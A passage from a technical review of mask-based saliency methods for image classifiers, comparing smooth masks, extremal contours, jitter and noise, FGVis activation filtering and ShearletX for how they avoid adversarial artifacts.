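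On 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, 68% of the average mask was on the object, compared with 63% for the 2019 masks. On VOC 2007 the figures were 44% and 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training took about three minutes per photograph.

For some photographs, training from different random weights produced plausible masks that did not overlap. Byra and Skibbe then searched for several masks per photograph, penalising overlap with earlier ones. The share of the mask on the object fell from 68% for the first mask to 42% for the second and 30% for the third. For a picture of a boat, later masks covered the sky and the water. Byra and Skibbe conclude that the network associates boats with their surroundings. This is plausible, but the search blurs the rest of the picture instead of removing it, so a blurred boat may have contributed to the score. All of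 these masks are smooth, so a reader cannot use smoothness to choose between them.

The most restrictive masks come from Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*. They draw a single closed curve around a centre that the search can move. In each direction $\theta$, the distance from the centre to the curve is basically an average radius plus a few waves:

$$\hat r(\theta)=r_0+\operatorname{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,e^{ik\theta}$$

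The mask is 1 inside the curve and 0 outside, with an edge that gets sharper during the search. Each complex coefficient $w_k$ counts as two numbers, so with $K=5$ the mask has only 13 free values, including two for the centre and one for $r_0$. A penalty of $k^2|w_k|^2$ discourages wiggly outlines. The region has no holes, and a straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside the region.

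Karimzadeh and colleagues compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise an image before any classification, instead of optimizing a class score. The part inside the curve should keep the embedding close to the original, and blurring that part should change the embedding as much as possible. The method therefore also works for DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, but it explains the network's overall summary, which may include more than one class.

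They tested it on 100 photographs each from ImageNet and COCO and measured how much of each map lay within the annotated objects:

| Photographs | Network | 2019 smooth masks | Contours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet | DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO | ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO | DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The contours did better in three of the four settings, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all of them. The measure also rewards a mask for being on an object whether or not the network relies on that object.

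A separate faithfulness score measures how well a map predicts the effect of perturbing the image. On ResNet-50, the contours scored lower (0.050) than the 2019 masks (0.091). For the contours on DINO, Karimzadeh and colleagues report 0.045 in their main results but −0.033 in an appendix, with an interval that includes zero, so it is unclear whether the contours mark the parts of the image that DINO uses.

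They argue that contours avoid adversarial solutions by construction. Thirteen values rule out scattered dots, but the search could still settle on a compact region in the wrong place.

### Thin structures

Smooth and coarse masks cannot represent thin regions of evidence. Qi and colleagues found 28 by 28 masks more pleasing to look at, but sometimes had to use full resolution for thin parts such as the legs of a daddy longlegs.

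In the pixel example, suppose a leg two pixels wide runs straight through a cell, and replacing any of its 16 pixels lowers the logit by 0.002. If the effects of the 48 background pixels cancel, deleting the cell lowers the logit by 0.032, or 0.0005 per unit of size penalty. That is no better than the background cells that happen to lower the logit most, although every pixel of the leg is real evidence. Even if the search deletes the cell, three quarters of the marked area is background, so a reader cannot tell whether the network used the leg or what lies next to it.

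Contours are even more limited. Karimzadeh and colleagues keep the radius above a minimum of about 11 pixels for an image 224 pixels wide, so the region is always at least about 22 pixels across. They acknowledge that the method handles elongated objects poorly, even with several contours.

Low resolution can hide serious faults in a classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Grad-CAM's low-resolution map highlighted only the chest, but high-resolution masks from iGOS++ sometimes marked a printed character in the corner of the image. The researchers confirmed that the character alone was enough for the network to classify some patients as having the disease. Removing the characters from the data made the classifiers generalise significantly better.

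### Smooth perturbations can be adversarial too

Smoothness does not guarantee that a mask is free of adversarial artifacts, because adversarial perturbations do not always need fine detail. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that attacks can succeed by changing only the low frequencies of an image, which are its broad, gradual variations in brightness and colour.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks work well because of the low frequencies or just because the attacker has fewer options to search. They restricted perturbations of ImageNet photographs to a subset of frequency components, about 18% of them in one setting. The lowest frequencies always worked better than equally large sets of middle, high or randomly chosen ones. Shrinking the perturbation to a coarse grid and enlarging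 it again, as with an upsampled mask, gave the same trends.

Smoothness still makes attacks harder on undefended networks, where the low-frequency attack was less successful than an unrestricted one. It had an advantage only against networks trained to resist attacks, which were roughly as vulnerable to smooth perturbations as undefended ones. Training the explained network to resist attacks would therefore not make a smooth mask trustworthy. At the strength Sharma and colleagues used, a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255, the smooth perturbations were visible but hardly changed what people recognized in the picture.

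A mask can change an image in fewer ways than these attacks can, and the reference image determines how many. With a grey reference of 128, a mask that varies gradually between 1 and 0.8 darkens the clear sky, which has a brightness of 200, by up to 14.4 levels in broad, soft patches. This is within the limit of 16. With a blurred reference, a mask cannot create any pattern in a clear sky. More generally, a blurred copy keeps the low frequencies, so a smooth mask mostly fades fine detail and adds few broad patterns. The exception is texture about as coarse as the mask's cells. Fixing the area, as in the 2019 method, also helps because it pushes mask values towards 0 and 1, which discourages faint shading.

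Smooth masks may protect less against adversarial artifacts on vision transformers than on convolutional networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked images and then filtered out everything above a certain frequency. With only low frequencies left, convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well, but transformers, including ViT-B/16, were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images. For transformers, then, more of the attack was in the low frequencies, which a smoothness constraint does not remove. The study used small images from CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, and its attacks could change any pixel in any direction, so the result is only a reason to test smooth masks on transformers separately.

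Newer vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), an attack restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of 400 samples without changing any pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255.

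## Jitter, noise and random replacement

TV penalties and coarse grids limit the patterns that a mask can contain. Another approach is to keep changing the conditions under which the classifier sees the mask. The search then minimises the average score over random variations of the masked image:

$$\min_m\ \lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[f_c(\tilde{x}_\omega(m))\big]$$

Here $\omega$ stands for whatever varies, and $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ is the average over its random values. Gradient descent estimates this average from one or a few draws of $\omega$ at each step, and over hundreds of steps the parts of the gradient that depend on a particular draw mostly cancel. To reach a low average, a mask must lower the score for most draws.

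Researchers use words like "stochastic" and "jitter" for three different things: shifting the mask against the image, adding noise to the image before taking gradients, and redrawing the content that replaces the masked parts. If the score is linear, shifting makes scattered masks much less effective, noise in the image makes no difference on average, and a constantly changing replacement has the same effect as filling the masked parts with its average colour.

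### Shifting the mask against the image

Fong and Vedaldi argue that an explanation should generalise, like any other predictor, so it shouldn't depend on the details of a single mask. Their full objective is

$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau),M)\big)\big]$$

where $M$ is the enlarged and blurred mask, $x(\cdot-\tau)$ is the photograph shifted by $\tau$ pixels, and $\Phi$ applies the mask. By default, the shift is a whole number from 0 to 3, all equally likely.

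In the earlier example with 50,176 pixels, fully replacing one pixel moves the logit by 0.002, up or down at random. Suppose the mask shifts by 0 to 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which gives 16 possible offsets. Each mask value then acts on 16 different pixels, and its effect is the average of theirs. If the 16 signs are independent, most of the effects cancel, and the average has a typical size of about 0.0004. Inside the object, where 60% of the pixels support the class, the average effect is still 0.0004 per pixel. The typical scattered pixel therefore no longer has a larger effect than the average pixel inside the object.

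The number of jitter offsets matters, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it in two ways. Their paper mentions drawing "an integer", which could mean that the same number applies to both axes. *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* instead describes a two-dimensional shift that can also be negative.

| Shifts | Offsets | Average effect of one mask pixel on the logit |
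|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.002 |
| 0 to 3, same number for both axes | 4 | 0.00075 |
| 0 to 3, separate number for each axis | 16 | 0.0004 |
| −3 to 3, separate number for each axis | 49 | 0.0002 |

With only four diagonal offsets, a typical scattered pixel would still have almost twice the effect of an object pixel.

Even with 16 offsets, some mask positions meet 11 or more helpful pixels out of 16 by chance, and a free mask can select exactly those positions. With $\lambda=0.0001$ and no other penalty, the best mask replaces about 3,800 pixels, of which only about 30% are on the object. It lowers the objective from 0.88 to about 0.54, compared with 0.30 without jitter. Neighbouring mask positions share 12 of their 16 pixels, so they tend to be helpful together, and the mask would contain small clumps instead of single dots. A reader might find the clumps more convincing, although they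 are just as meaningless.

These figures assume that the signs are independent, but the signs of real neighbouring pixels are not. If the signs come in blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, 16 offsets may cover only four independent blocks, which raises the average effect from 0.0004 to 0.00075. If the signs alternate like a checkerboard, the 16 effects cancel completely. So small shifts work best against the finest patterns and do little against patterns more than a few pixels wide.

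The effect of jitter also depends on whether the mask or the photograph moves. The formula shifts the photograph under a fixed mask, but the list of settings in the same paper describes jittering the mask. The two are equivalent for a network that responds identically wherever an object appears, but not for a linear classifier. If a clear sky slides under a fixed mask with a grey reference, the colour difference and the weight at each mask pixel stay the same, so nothing cancels.

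The filters in a convolutional network slide over the image, but strided layers tie the gradient to a fixed grid. If the mask moves, each mask value lines up equally often with the high and low positions of a 1, 2, 1, 2 pattern in the gradient, so the pattern averages out. If only the photograph moves, the pattern stays aligned with the mask. On a vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide, shifts of up to 3 pixels would leave much of the patch pattern in place whether or not the mask moves.

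Jitter also makes thin evidence harder to mark. If a vertical leg is two pixels wide, each mask value can land on it at no more than two of the four horizontal offsets, so the value's effect is halved. The mask has to be five pixels wide to remove the leg at every offset.

Jitter adds little on a coarse grid. A cell of 8 by 8 pixels already averages 64 effects, and shifting it by 0 to 3 pixels reduces the typical effect of a background cell by only about another 16%. Fong and Vedaldi used jitter with a coarse grid and a TV penalty but did not test it separately, so its contribution has not been measured.

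### Moving the masked image as a whole

The 2019 smooth-mask method has a different kind of jitter. In Facebook's implementation, *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, the "jitter" option mirrors the masked image left to right at every second step, although the documentation calls the flips random. The mask flips with the photograph, so each mask value stays on the same pixel. An artifact has to work in both orientations, but if its effects in the two orientations were independent, the average effect in the pixel example would only fall from 0.002 to 0.001. The method's protection against artifacts must therefore come mostly from its smooth masks.

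SEAMS, the preservation search in *What Pixels Are Enough?* from July 2026, moves the masked image much more. At each step, it rotates the image by up to 25 degrees, crops it to between half and all of its original side length, and enlarges the crop to full size. It may also mirror, blur or recolour the result. Each part of the photograph therefore lands on different positions in the network's grid from step to step, including the patch grid of a vision transformer. Judged by eye, the SEAMS maps for transformers show much less of the patch grid than maps from older methods. The random movements may be why, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

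Moving the photograph and mask together keeps thin structures aligned with the mask, but the mask can still be fitted to the photograph's texture. For example, a mask that blurs every second bright stripe of a striped shirt creates the same coarser stripes wherever the shirt appears. Shifting only the mask by one stripe would break that match.

### Noise in the image

I-GOS, the search by Qi and colleagues, adds noise while computing its gradients. At each step, it averages the gradient over $S$ points, usually 20, between the current masked image and the reference, and each point gets its own noise image $n_s$:

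$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,f_c\Big(\Phi\big(x+n_s,\tfrac{s}{S}\,m\big)\Big)$$

The noise is part of the photograph, so the mask fades it along with everything else. At most 5% of the noise is left at the point nearest the reference.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* adds noise to prevent the gradient from becoming adversarial. Averaging gradients over noisy copies gives the gradient of a smoothed score, in which fast ripples nearly vanish. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a wave of frequency $\nu$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\nu^2/2}$. The ripple mentioned earlier, with a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1,000, had a maximum slope of 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 reduces that slope to about 0.11 but hardly changes a slow wave with a frequency of 1.

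Averaging gradients over noisy copies helps only if the misleading gradients come from ripples in the logit. In the 50,176-pixel example, the logit has no ripples and its gradient is the same at every noisy copy, so the average still favours the same scattered pixels. For a similar reason, training on noisy images did little against Goodfellow and colleagues' attack.

In the same ablation that removed the TV penalty, Qi and colleagues also tested I-GOS without the noise, and with steps of a fixed size instead of a search for a good step size each time:

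| Score and mask resolution | Complete I-GOS | Without noise | With fixed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, 224 by 224 | 0.5246 | 0.4194 | 0.5024 |
| Deletion, 224 by 224 | 0.0336 | 0.0559 | 0.0393 |
| Insertion, 28 by 28 | 0.5701 | 0.5634 | 0.5403 |
| Deletion, 28 by 28 | 0.0899 | 0.0872 | 0.0906 |

At full resolution, removing the noise lowers the insertion score by a fifth and makes the deletion score two thirds worse. On the coarse grid, it barely changes either score.

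Qi and colleagues present the noise as a safeguard against adversarial masks, but it probably also helps the search find better masks of any kind, perhaps because a smoother score has fewer poor local optima. When they removed the TV penalty, deletion improved while insertion got worse, as one would expect if the search had found more artifacts. Removing the noise, by contrast, made both scores worse at full resolution, as did fixing the step size, which is a change to the optimizer rather than a safeguard. The ablation cannot show how much of the noise's benefit at full resolution comes from avoiding artifacts.

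The noise doesn't prevent every artifact either. The failed mask that Qi and colleagues themselves call adversarial came from the complete method.

### Fixed noise and fresh noise

Noise can also serve as the reference image, and the result then depends heavily on whether the search draws it once or keeps redrawing it. Suppose the image is a blank wall with a brightness of 128 everywhere, and the classifier's logit rises or falls by 0.0001 per brightness level at each pixel, with the direction chosen at random for each pixel. With a constant grey reference of 128, the mask cannot change the logit, because replacing a pixel leaves it unchanged.

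Now suppose the reference is a single fixed noise image in which every pixel is either 108 or 148. Replacing a pixel changes its brightness by 20 levels and the logit by 0.002. The change lowers the logit for about half of the pixels, and a free mask can select just those. This recreates the 50,176-pixel example on a wall that contains no evidence.

If the search redraws the noise at every step, the same pixel might be 108 in one step and 148 in the next. The noise's average effect on a linear score is zero, so there is no consistent noise pattern for the mask to select.

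Fresh noise also has limits. If noise averaging 128 replaces a sky with a brightness of 200, it still darkens each pixel by 72 levels on average, and for a linear score it is no better than plain grey. A real network may also respond to the noise's grainy texture or to its border with the rest of the photograph, and both remain when the individual pixels change.

Fong and Vedaldi don't say whether they redrew the noise during the search, so their finding that noise references produce artifacts more easily than blur may apply only to fixed noise.

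Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, replace masked areas with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph, but they also don't specify whether each training step uses new noise. They jointly train a classifier and a network that produces masks to explain it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fine-grained noise appeared in the masks when they removed the smoothness penalty, and the insertion score fell from 61.06% to 58.88%. So noisy replacement alone did not keep the masks smooth, even though the classifier was learning from masked images.

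### Replacement that changes in kind

Dabkowski and Gal vary the type of replacement as well as its pixel values. Each time they apply a mask, they use either a blurred copy of the photograph or a random colour with Gaussian noise added, with equal probability. A mask that works only with one type of replacement therefore fails about half the time.

Random replacement also dilutes evidence that the replacement itself introduces. In the earlier zebra example, painting part of the sand green lowered the probability of "zebra" from 0.99 to 0.27. If only one replacement in ten looks like grass and the others have no effect, the average probability is 0.92, so marking the sand improves the search objective much less.

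Dabkowski and Gal say the random scheme greatly improved their masks, but they give no scores with and without it. They used it to train a network on 250,000 images to produce masks for any photograph. Such a network has little opportunity to fit each mask to one photograph's peculiarities, so the improvement may not carry over to a search that optimizes one mask at a time. They are more cautious about noisy colour in general, saying it makes a reliable artifact only "slightly harder" to produce, and they still consider a smooth mask necessary.

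SEAMS does optimize one mask per photograph. At each step, it makes four new distractors by distorting the photograph itself. It rotates the photograph by any angle, swirls it, changes its colours and covers parts of it with grey rectangles. It also makes four blurred copies, each with a newly drawn blur strength. The masked image combines all three kinds of content:

$$\tilde{x}=m\cdot x+\min(1-m,\alpha)\cdot x_{\text{distractor}}+(\text{remaining share})\cdot x_{\text{blur}}$$

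The distractors are meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. Their share of the replacement depends on $\alpha$, the budget for how much of the photograph the mask may keep. The search starts with $\alpha=0.25$, so a fully masked pixel is one quarter distractor and three quarters blur. But the search also minimizes $\alpha$. For class probabilities on the vision transformer ViT-S/16, the final budget averaged 0.017. At that value the replacement is almost entirely blur, and a distractor pixel 100 brightness levels away from the blurred one changes the result by less than 2 levels.

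The finished masks seem to depend on the blur. The average class probability was lower with a grey reference than with a blurred one, though the gap varied widely between photographs. For a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability was 1.000 with blur and 0.261 with grey. For a spaniel it was 0.932 and 0.341, while for a carousel the two values were almost identical. SEAMS interprets the gap as a measure of how much a mask relies on the blurred surroundings. Grey may also lower the probability by itself, but nothing in the search discouraged reliance on blur, because every draw included some.

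### Artifacts that survive randomness

Averaging over random variations is also a standard way to make adversarial attacks stronger. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues wanted attacks that keep working when someone photographs an object from a new angle or distance. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for an altered image $x'$ that makes a false label $y$ likely on average:

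$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here $T$ is a set of random transformations, such as rotation, scaling and added noise. A further constraint keeps $x'$ close to the original. This method produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints.

The jittered mask objective has the same form. It averages a class score over random transformations, and the optimizer searches for the input that changes this average most. The main difference is that a mask can change the image only in restricted ways. Randomness therefore removes fragile artifacts, but a search that optimizes over the random draws can still find robust ones. The clumps in the pixel example are robust in this sense because they lower the average score over all 16 offsets without marking the object.

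Wider variation makes robust artifacts harder to find, but it can also remove real evidence. Shifting the mask by 20 pixels would disrupt most small patterns, but it would also prevent any mask from singling out an eye or a whisker. Random colours would make it harder to explain a class that the network recognises by its colour.

The variation also needs to match the artifact. Left-right flips don't suppress a symmetrical pattern, and redrawing the replacement doesn't prevent a mask from cutting each leg of a daddy longlegs into pieces, because these cuts lower the score with any replacement that doesn't look like a leg.

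## Constraints that keep fine detail

Smooth and coarse masks lose fine detail, which is sometimes the evidence a classifier uses. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) argue that the pattern a classifier relies on often lies on top of patterns that don't affect its output, so a smooth mask has to keep or remove them together. They give the example of a photograph of a child playing a harp. None of the older methods they tried separated the harp from the child, so the maps don't show whether the network needs a player to recognise a harp.

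A full-resolution mask solves only part of this problem. It can separate the wires of a fence from a dog behind them because they occupy different pixels, but it can't separate light from texture when they share pixels, as they usually do. Suppose soft light makes a piece of cloth 20 brightness levels brighter than the reference, and the weave adds 10 levels at one pixel and subtracts 10 at the next. The two pixels then differ from the reference by 30 and 10. Showing the weave without the light would require differences of 10 and −10, but no mask value between 0 and 1 can turn 10 into −10.

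### Limiting what the mask can activate

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) introduces FGVis, a method that leaves the mask free and puts the constraint inside the network. FGVis has separate mask values for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 free values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has no smoothness penalty and uses plain grey as its reference. Without a further safeguard, this combination would be highly prone to artifacts. Wagner and colleagues chose grey because it gives the network little evidence for any class. On the convolutional network VGG16, the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, was 6.31 for a grey image and 4.83 for strongly blurred photographs, out of a maximum of 6.91.

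The constraint applies to neurons, the units in a network's inner layers. Each neuron responds to one feature at one position, and its activation is the strength of that response. Wagner and colleagues' rule is that the masked image may not activate any neuron more strongly than the original photograph did. If $h_i^l(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ on the photograph $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the masked image, the rule is

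$$\begin{cases}0\le h_i^l(\tilde{x})\le h_i^l(x) & \text{if } h_i^l(x)\ge 0\\[2pt] h_i^l(x)\le h_i^l(\tilde{x})\le 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The lower line covers networks whose neurons can have negative activations. If a neuron for curved edges has an activation of 0.8 on the photograph, a mask may lower it as far as 0 but may not raise it above 0.8. A neuron at 0 must stay at 0. The masked image should then contain only features that the photograph had in the same place.

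Wagner and colleagues could have added a penalty for breaking the rule, but that would have meant tuning another weight. Extra layers that clip the activations would have changed the network they wanted to explain. They filter the gradient instead. During backpropagation, each neuron receives a gradient $\bar\gamma$ from the layers above and passes on

$$\gamma=\begin{cases}\bar\gamma & \text{if } h_i^l(\tilde{x}) \text{ is within its limits}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

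The class score is computed as usual. In a network with ReLUs, only neurons that were active on the original photograph can influence the search. A neuron that was inactive never passes on any gradient, because the slope of its ReLU is zero while it stays inactive, and as soon as it becomes active it exceeds its limit and the filter blocks it.

However, the filter does not enforce the rule. A change the search makes because of a permitted neuron can push another neuron over its limit, and that neuron then affects the score like any other. The filter also blocks the gradient that would bring that neuron back within its limit. Wagner and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

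### A limousine in a photograph of a lizard

A preservation search for a class that is not in the photograph should return nothing. Wagner and colleagues tested this with a photograph that VGG16 classified as an agama, a kind of lizard. They set "limousine" as the target class, started from a fully grey image, and let the search add parts of the photograph. Without the filter, the search produced mostly artificial structures, which VGG16 labelled "limousine" with a probability of 1, but with the filter the image stayed grey.

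Wagner and colleagues repeated the search for "agama". The filtered search returned a recognisable lizard, while the unfiltered one returned a much sparser picture. They assume that invented structures had replaced some of the real evidence.

A larger test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and targeted the class the network considered least likely for each. Another test ran the search on a single black image for 998 classes. Both tests left out the size penalty, and its removal makes it easier to produce a false class. The table shows how often the search produced one.

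| Network | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Black image, no filter | Black image, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The results for the black image show adversarial artifacts very clearly. Both the image and the reference are uniform, so any pattern in the masked image must come from the mask, yet the unfiltered search could produce every class tested.

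The low percentages with the filter are harder to interpret. The filter changes only the gradient, so all the masks that fooled the networks would still fool them. The test measures whether a search with the filtered gradient finds those masks, which is reasonable because someone looking for an explanation is not trying to attack the network. But a filter that blocked every gradient would also have scored 0%, so the test means little without evidence that the filtered search still finds real objects. Wagner and colleagues' pictures provide some evidence. On a photograph of a fence, for instance, the mask marked mainly the fence's pixels.

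### Misleading combinations of permitted activations

The least likely class is also an easy case for the filter, because a photograph of a lizard activates few neurons that support "limousine". The rule limits each activation separately and does not restrict how they combine. Suppose the logit for "limousine" is twice the activation for shiny surfaces plus twice the activation for long straight edges, minus three times the activation for scales. A photograph of a lizard on a metal railing has activations of 1, 1 and 2, so the logit is −2. If the mask hides the scales, the logit rises to 4. The rule permits this mask because no activation has increased, even though the evidence it shows for a limousine is a railing.

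The filter works against this trick in earlier layers. If one feature was keeping a neuron inactive, removing that feature would activate the neuron, and the filter would block the neuron's gradient. The filter does not cover the final class scores, so misleading combinations are least constrained there. Related classes would be a stricter test than unlikely ones because they share more features, as two breeds of dog do.

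Deletion searches are a bigger gap because the rule forbids only new activations, and a deletion search can succeed just by reducing existing ones. For example, cutting the legs of a daddy longlegs into pieces weakens the response of neurons that detect long lines, without exceeding their limits. Wagner and colleagues got their finest masks from deletion searches, but both of their tests of the filter used searches that build a picture up from grey.

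Wagner and colleagues' deletion masks for ResNet50 have a visible grid pattern, which continues more faintly outside the object. Nothing in the photograph explains the grid, but strided convolutions and max-pooling leave similar patterns in gradients. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is responsible but leave the question open. If they are right, the filter does not remove all the structure that the network imposes on the mask.

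FGVis achieved a deletion score of 0.0644 on ResNet50, compared with 0.1076 for RISE. Wagner and colleagues attribute the lower score to FGVis's fine detail. But artifacts also lower the deletion score, and the researchers report neither an insertion score nor a deletion score for the same search without the filter.

Two other results support FGVis better because they come from checking the masks against evidence outside the search. Masks for school buses kept the colour yellow, while those for minivans mostly kept edges and often lost the colour. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of whole photographs. Of the correctly classified images, 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans, so the masks had correctly shown which class depends on colour.

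The other check used photographs of the retina in which experts had marked signs of diabetic eye disease. Some of these signs, called small red dots, cover only a few pixels. FGVis found them in 86.0% of the photographs that contained them, while an earlier method with coarse maps found them in 50%. With a smoothness penalty, FGVis would probably have missed many of these dots.

Wagner and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and their rule does not transfer directly to vision transformers. A transformer's attention layers divide a fixed total of attention among the patches of an image. If a mask reduces attention to one patch, attention to others must rise, so even a harmless mask would break a rule that forbids increases in attention.

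### Masking edges and textures

Kolek and colleagues' own method, ShearletX, masks the shearlets that make up a picture instead of its pixels. A shearlet is an elongated ripple with a particular position, size and orientation. Any picture is a sum of shearlets, each multiplied by a number called its coefficient. Large shearlets represent soft light and shade, and small ones edges and texture. The light and the weave in the cloth example have different coefficients, so a mask on the coefficients can keep one and remove the other.

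Let $S$ be the transform from pixels to coefficients, $S^{-1}$ the transform back to pixels, and $m$ a mask with one value per coefficient. ShearletX solves

$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}_u\Big[f_c\big(S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x)+(1-m)\cdot u)\big)\Big]-\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1-\lambda_2\big\lVert S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x))\big\rVert_1$$

This is a preservation objective with random replacement and no term that rewards smoothness. The noise $u$ has the same average and spread as the photograph's own coefficients at each size and orientation, and the search averages over 16 draws. The $\lambda_1$ term limits how many coefficients the mask keeps. The $\lambda_2$ term limits how much of the picture is left after the transform back to pixels, which removes blurry areas that an earlier version of the method retained.

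The final explanation is the image $S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x))$, without the noise. It keeps colour only where colour affects the network's output, such as on the brown head of a foxhound.

The mask is protected against artifacts even though it has more free values than a free pixel mask. For a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the transform produces 49 coefficients per pixel for each colour channel, and the three channels share one set of mask values. The mask therefore has about 3.2 million values, 64 times as many as a free mask for a standard ImageNet network.

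### The theorem about new edges

Kolek and colleagues define artifacts more narrowly than earlier researchers did, as edges in the explanation that are not in the photograph. They state a theorem that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create such edges in a continuous image, an idealised picture with unlimited resolution. They describe the edges of an image $x$ by its wavefront set $\mathrm{WF}(x)$, which contains every position and direction in which the image changes abruptly. If $\hat{x}=S^{-1}(m\cdot S(x))$ is the explanation, the theorem is

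$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat{x})\subseteq \mathrm{WF}(x)$$

The proof depends on how quickly the coefficients shrink as the shearlets get smaller. Where the image is smooth, they shrink faster than any power of the shearlet's size, and multiplying them by mask values between 0 and 1 cannot slow this down. An image is smooth wherever its coefficients shrink this fast, so the explanation must also be smooth there. A pixel mask, by contrast, can introduce an edge in a smooth region such as a clear sky.

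The published proof assumes, without justification, that the coefficients of the explanation are the masked coefficients of the photograph. This can be false when a transform stores the same information more than once. Suppose a transform stores the number 6 twice, as (6, 6), and converts back by averaging. Masking the second copy leaves (6, 0), which converts back to 3, but the transform stores 3 as (3, 3), so the masked coefficient is no longer zero. The theorem is probably still true, because shearlets that are far apart or point in very different directions hardly overlap, but the proof would need to show this. Kolek and colleagues' similar theorem for wavelets, which are ripples without the elongated shape, avoids the problem by assuming a transform without duplication.

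Digital photographs also have limited resolution, so coefficients cannot shrink indefinitely, and the theorem is only a guide in practice. It offers little protection in grass or fur, which have edges almost everywhere.

### Counting new edges

To measure artifacts in digital photographs, Kolek and colleagues introduced the hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac{\#\big(\text{edges in the explanation that are not in the photograph}\big)}{\#\big(\text{edges in the photograph}\big)}$$

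An edge detector marks the pixels that belong to edges. If it marks 5,000 pixels in the photograph and 1,200 in the explanation, and 200 of those 1,200 were not marked in the photograph, the score is 200/5,000, or 0.04.

Four kinds of masks were computed for 500 ImageNet photographs on the convolutional network ResNet18. Free pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores. On a photograph that the network correctly labelled "barn", the free mask produced an artificial barn. The 2019 smooth masks by Fong and colleagues scored close to zero. ShearletX and its wavelet version scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but their highest scores were far below those of the free masks.

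The free masks in this test also used random noise as the replacement, averaged over 16 draws. Evidently, random replacement alone did not stop a free mask from adding edges.

Kolek and colleagues also scored each explanation by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image's information it retained. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. ShearletX scored higher than the smooth masks under each of three measures of information. With entropy as the measure, the free masks scored highest despite their artifacts, and Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because of their hallucination scores.

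The hallucination score can be too strict or too lenient. It penalizes a mask that correctly keeps only the relevant half of a long wall, because the cut adds an edge. It can miss a mask that fades every second stripe of a shirt, since this creates a coarser pattern without necessarily adding an edge, and it misses broad, soft shading, which has no edges to count.

A mask could also select real edges that together form a shape the photograph does not contain. When a network misclassified a photograph of clothes hangers as a crab, the ShearletX explanation showed something like a crab. Kolek and colleagues interpret this as the pattern that misled the network. It may be, but a search for a high "crab" score could also assemble a crab from the hangers' many curved edges even if that pattern did not cause the mistake. The hallucination score would be low in both cases.

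Another of their experiments suggests some caution. On 50 photographs, they started with no coefficients and restored them in the order given by the mask. The class probability rose quickly, then collapsed as they restored the coefficients the mask had rejected, in arbitrary order. This may be because partly restored pictures are unnatural inputs for a network, or because some of the selected edges support the class only when the rest of the photograph is missing.

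ShearletX took 54 seconds per photograph, compared with 12 for the smooth masks and 8 for the wavelet version. A later paper, *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), also optimizes a sparse mask on wavelet coefficients, which shows both where the evidence is and how fine it is. In its examples, the model relied heavily on texture.

### Networks that predict masks

Dabkowski and Gal blame the separate search for each photograph. In their view, such a search overfits the mask to the image, so it needs a large TV penalty, which makes the mask blurry. They train a second network to predict masks instead. It receives a photograph and a class and returns a mask in a single pass. Its training objective for each photograph is

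$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+\lambda_2\,\overline{m}-\log f_c(\tilde{x}_{\text{keep}})+\lambda_3\,f_c(\tilde{x}_{\text{remove}})^{\lambda_4}$$

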